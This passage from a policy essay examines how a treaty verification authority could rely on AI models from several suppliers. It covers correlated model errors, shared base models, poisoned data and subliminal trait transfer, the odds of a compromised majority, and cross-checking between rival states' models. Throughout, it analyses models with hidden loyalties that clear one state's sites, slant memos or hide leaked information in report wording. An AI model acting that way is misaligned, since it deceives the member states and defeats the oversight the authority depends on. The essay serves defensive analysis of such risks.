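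Voting still helped. On average, a single program failed on 387 of the million cases, and a group of three that went with the majority failed on 131. Most of the benefit came from outvoting a few very bad programs. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while no group of three failed more than 419 times. Voting could not correct a mistake that two of the three programs shared.

An authority would find independence harder to test than these researchers did, because they could run a million cases. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, a NASA paper, that testing can't justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently when the software must almost never fail. Member states would want to know whether two suppliers' models would both betray them in a vote on suspending the authority, and that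 vote might happen only once.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often 71 language models made the same mistakes on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong answers, so two models that were both wrong would pick the same one a third of the time by chance. They did so 60% of the time. More accurate models agreed more on their wrong answers, even when different companies had made them.

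Newer models have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, to judge which of two answers was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always err together.

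Hossain and colleagues convert such correlations into a number of independent judges. If *n* judges have an average correlation of *ρ*, they are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. Three judges with an average correlation of 0.56 are therefore equivalent to about 1.4, and adding more judges of the same kind would never bring the total above 1/0.56, or about 1.8. The formula measures the judges' combined information and doesn't predict how often their majority will be right.

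Tests on specialist work give similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority of the 15 models agreed on the right answer to 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model got 90.5% right. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but nobody could have known which model to believe. *ClinEdge* (2026) gave seven systems difficult medical cases, and on 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the systems chose the same wrong answer.

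Forecasts seem even more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites earlier research that puts the figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. An authority that asked three models whether a state was likely to break the treaty might learn little more than by asking one.

However, the size of the effect varies a lot. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the correlation between Claude and Gemini was 0.12 over 62 tasks, compared with 0.74 in the forecasting study. The tasks differed, and the model versions may have too. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) compared models from six companies and found an average correlation of 0.43 with one grading method and 0.21 with another. So an authority would have to measure two suppliers' independence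 on its own kind of work, using cases whose answers it already knew, instead of relying on published figures.

None of these studies measured loyalty. Three models that make the same mistake about a circle aren't doing so out of loyalty to anyone. But whatever causes their shared mistakes might also give them the same loyalty, and honest mistakes by other models can help a disloyal model win a vote.

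### Common causes

A common cause is a shared source, such as data, a base model or a chip, that can compromise several systems at once. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, lists what AI systems may share and argues that buying from a different company removes only part of this overlap. In support of this, Kim and colleagues found that, after allowing for accuracy and other factors, models from the same company agreed on their wrong answers only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than models from different companies.

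| Common cause | How it could compromise several suppliers | What an authority could do |
|---|---|---|
| **Overlapping data** | An attacker plants documents on public websites that several developers copy | Compare the suppliers' lists of sources, and plant harmless text in public places to see which models learn it |
| **Shared base model** | Two suppliers adapt the same downloadable model, including any loyalty it has | Require suppliers to declare the base model, and test for undeclared ones |
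| **Another model's outputs** | One supplier trains its model on text that another company's model wrote | Require a record of which models wrote which training text |
| **Chips and clouds** | One cloud company runs several suppliers' models and can read or alter their work | Run the models on its own machines, with chips from more than one designer |
| **Home government** | One state puts pressure on all the companies on its territory | Choose suppliers under different governments |

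Suppliers may not mention that their models are related. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public statement connecting the two. Such agreement doesn't prove a connection, but an authority that sees it should ask both companies where their models came from before counting them as separate suppliers.

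Training on another model's outputs is the least visible of these causes. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can acquire a trait, such as a fondness for owls, from strings of numbers written by a model with that trait, though nobody reading the numbers would notice anything. The transfer worked when the two models had the same base model and generally failed otherwise. An authority should therefore prefer suppliers whose models have different base models, and be especially wary of a supplier that trains its model on the outputs of another with the same base. Different base models would not protect the authority from readable text with a slant, such as invented accounts of inspections, because any model can learn from that.

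Chips are harder to diversify than models. Nvidia, Google and Amazon all design AI chips, but TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures the advanced chips of all three. A tampered chip could more plausibly leak data or shut down than bias a written report towards one state, because biasing the report would require changing a model's judgement in a particular direction. A cloud company's staff could do that more easily, since they could alter every model they host.

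It also matters that audit tools come from a different supplier than the products they check. Kim and colleagues had the best model from each company grade other models' answers. The graders marked a wrong answer as right whenever they had made the same mistake, so they overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from their own company. An authority that used a supplier's model to audit that supplier's products would have this problem even if nobody had tampered with the model or the products.

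Ghanem suggests a way to measure an audit tool's independence from a supplier. Testers divide the rate at which the tool misses flaws in the supplier's own work by the rate at which it misses flaws planted by other people. If a tool missed 30% of the supplier's flaws and 10% of the planted ones, the ratio would be 3. A ratio of 1 would mean that the tool was independent of that supplier, though it might not be independent of another.

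For some jobs, the most independent checker is an ordinary program with readable source code, rather than a language model. Such a program could compare a data centre's power use with the number of chips it had declared and flag every missing record. It has no training data to poison, so a common cause that affected all the models would not affect it. But it could not judge whether an operator's excuse was believable.

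### The arithmetic for three suppliers

Suppose an authority buys models from three suppliers, and each supplier independently has a 10% chance of being secretly compromised. These assumptions are illustrative, because nobody knows the real probabilities.

The chance that all three are sound is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%, so the chance that at least one is compromised is 27.1%. The chance that exactly two are compromised is 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 2.7%, and the chance that all three are is 0.1%, so the chance that two or more are compromised is 2.8%.

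If there is also a 5% chance that a common cause, such as a poisoned base model, compromises all three at once, the chance of two or more being compromised rises to 5% + 95% × 2.8%, or about 7.7%. The common cause accounts for nearly two thirds of that.

| Number of suppliers | At least one compromised | Majority compromised | At least one, with a common cause | Majority, with a common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
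| 1 | 10% | 10% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| 3 | 27.1% | 2.8% | 30.7% | 7.7% |
| 5 | 41.0% | 0.9% | 43.9% | 5.8% |

If the suppliers fail independently, going from three to five cuts the risk of a compromised majority by more than two thirds. With the common cause, the risk falls by only a quarter, and adding more suppliers could never bring it below 5%. An authority with three suppliers would probably do better to look for what they share than to hire a fourth.

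The 10% figures aren't really independent either. An intelligence service that wanted to influence the authority would try every supplier. If SRF's report on Omnisec is right, American intelligence had ties to two competing Swiss makers of cipher machines. But two compromised suppliers may serve different states, and then their systems would not vote together, so the 2.8% is too high in that respect.

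### Decisions and secrets

Majority voting protects decisions because an attacker needs two of the three models. It doesn't protect secrets, because each model reads the authority's records and one leak is enough. In this example, going from one supplier to three cuts the risk of a compromised majority from 10% to 2.8%, but raises the risk of having at least one compromised model, which could leak records, from 10% to 27.1%. Inspection records could reveal where a state keeps its best chips, so some members might think this a bad trade.

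An authority could reduce the risk by running all the models on its own machines with no outside connection, so that no supplier received the records. A disloyal model might still hide information in the wording of a published report, but this would be slow and somebody would have to know how to read it. The authority could also give each supplier a third of the records, but then the models could no longer vote on the same case.

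One disloyal model can weaken a majority vote even when the other models are honest, because honest models make mistakes. Suppose each honest model fails to recommend an inspection for 10% of the sites that need one, and that these mistakes are independent. With three honest models, the majority misses 2.8% of these sites. If one of the three always clears State A's sites, the majority misses 19% of State A's sites that need an inspection, because a mistake by either of the other two models is enough. A single disloyal model would therefore make State A almost seven times as likely to avoid a needed inspection. If honest models missed only 1% of the sites that need one, the majority would miss about 2% of State A's.

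The authority could instead send inspectors whenever any one of the models recommended it. State A's model could then protect a site only if both of the others missed it, which would happen 1% of the time if their mistakes were independent and 10% of the time if they always made the same ones. But this rule would cause more unnecessary inspections, even if all the models were honest. If each independently recommended inspecting 5% of the innocent sites, inspectors would visit about 14% of them. A model loyal to State A could also ask for inspections of all State B's sites. Human staff would have to review requests that only one model supported.

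Voting suits questions with a yes or no answer, but much of the authority's work would consist of memos, and a supplier's loyalty might show only in which facts a memo puts first. For memos, the authority could ask each model to write its own and give the members all three.

Memos from several suppliers would have helped in the imagined suspension vote, in which a newcomer abstained after reading that monitoring would be down for five months. If two other memos had given three months, the newcomer would have had a reason to question the difference. Separate suppliers offer some protection against a loyalty that shows only in a rare event, which audits are likely to miss. Nobody has to find the loyalty beforehand, as long as the members read all the memos and the other suppliers are sound.

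A record of the models' disagreements would help auditors in the meantime. For example, they would know to examine one model first if it disagreed with the majority on 40 of 500 files about State A, usually in State A's favour, while each of the others did so on about ten.

### Models from rival states

Suppliers in one country share a government, so an authority might prefer models from states that distrust each other. An American and a Chinese model, for example, could read the same records and check each other's conclusions. If one favoured its home state, the other would probably point this out. Forethought similarly suggests that the systems of competing AI projects could monitor each other in high-stakes settings, as long as the projects were about equally capable.

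**Deadlock.** With two models there is no majority when they disagree, so the authority needs a rule for disagreements. Knight and Leveson describe two older systems that had such a rule. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings, and if their outputs differed by too much for too long, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures. On railways around Gothenburg, Sweden, the signals turned red if two programs disagreed.

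Both rules work because stopping is safe, but an authority has no equivalent safe default. If disagreement between the models blocked an inspection, each state's model could veto inspections of its own country. If disagreement triggered one automatically, each state could use its model to harass the other with inspections. In a dispute over suspending the system, either default would favour one side.

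The authority could send disagreements between models to human staff, but this takes people. If the models read 1,000 files a month and disagreed on 150, and a person needed four hours for each, the work would take about four full-time staff. A state that wanted to block the process could have its model disagree about everything. The authority could respond by requiring the models to produce evidence instead of verdicts. The Chinese model would have to point to the nine days missing from an American site's power records, and the American model would have to point to whatever explained the gap. Anyone could check whether the records were missing without trusting either model.

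That arrangement resembles a trial with two opposing lawyers, and it fails if both sides want to hide the same thing. If the United States and China were both training models above the treaty's limit, neither would gain by having its model report the violations. The other members would need a model of their own to detect them.

**Unequal capability.** The weaker model would be a poor check on the stronger one. Kim and colleagues found that graders underrated models more accurate than themselves, because a grader can't give credit for a right answer to a question it gets wrong. A weak checker would therefore accuse an honest, stronger model of errors it hadn't made. It would also be more likely to miss a subtle slant. The state with the better model could then dismiss true accusations as the weaker model's mistakes.

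Weaker models can still help, though. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of five small, openly available ones. Adding the five small models to six leading ones raised the group's effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The majority's accuracy rose from 90% to 91.5% on one set of questions and from 67.3% to 71.3% on the other. A mediocre model from a third state might catch something that two excellent ones missed, if somebody looked at its objections.

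Somebody also has to write the software that sends the files to the models, collects their answers and adds them up. Whoever controls it could change the result without touching any model. The adding up is easy to secure, because the program could be a page long and every member could run it on the original answers. The files are harder to secure. If one contractor's software selects and translates the records, any distortion it introduces will reach every model, and they may all come to the same wrong conclusion even if none has a hidden loyalty. Ghanem lists such shared tools among the sources of common failures.

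Members could give every delegation a hash of the original records, so that each could check that nothing had gone missing on the way to the models. They could also withhold the other models' answers from each model until it had given its own. Staff should likewise reach their own judgment before reading the models' answers, since, as Ghanem points out, a person who reads them first is no longer an independent check.

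In April 2025 Forethought wrote that all the frontier developers were American. Even if an authority added the best Chinese companies, its leading suppliers would come from only two states, the same two whose data centres most needed inspecting. Each state would have to put its models' weights in a building where the other's engineers worked, or run the models at home and ask the rest of the world to trust the answers.

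The smaller members could pay for a third model, perhaps by adapting a downloadable one, which would save years but bring back the shared ancestry they were trying to avoid. They could instead train one from scratch, but it would cost much more and probably be weaker. Either way, the third model would decide every case in which the other two disagreed, so the two great powers would have a strong interest in compromising it. They might do so by secretly buying the supplier together, as American and West German intelligence did with Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines.
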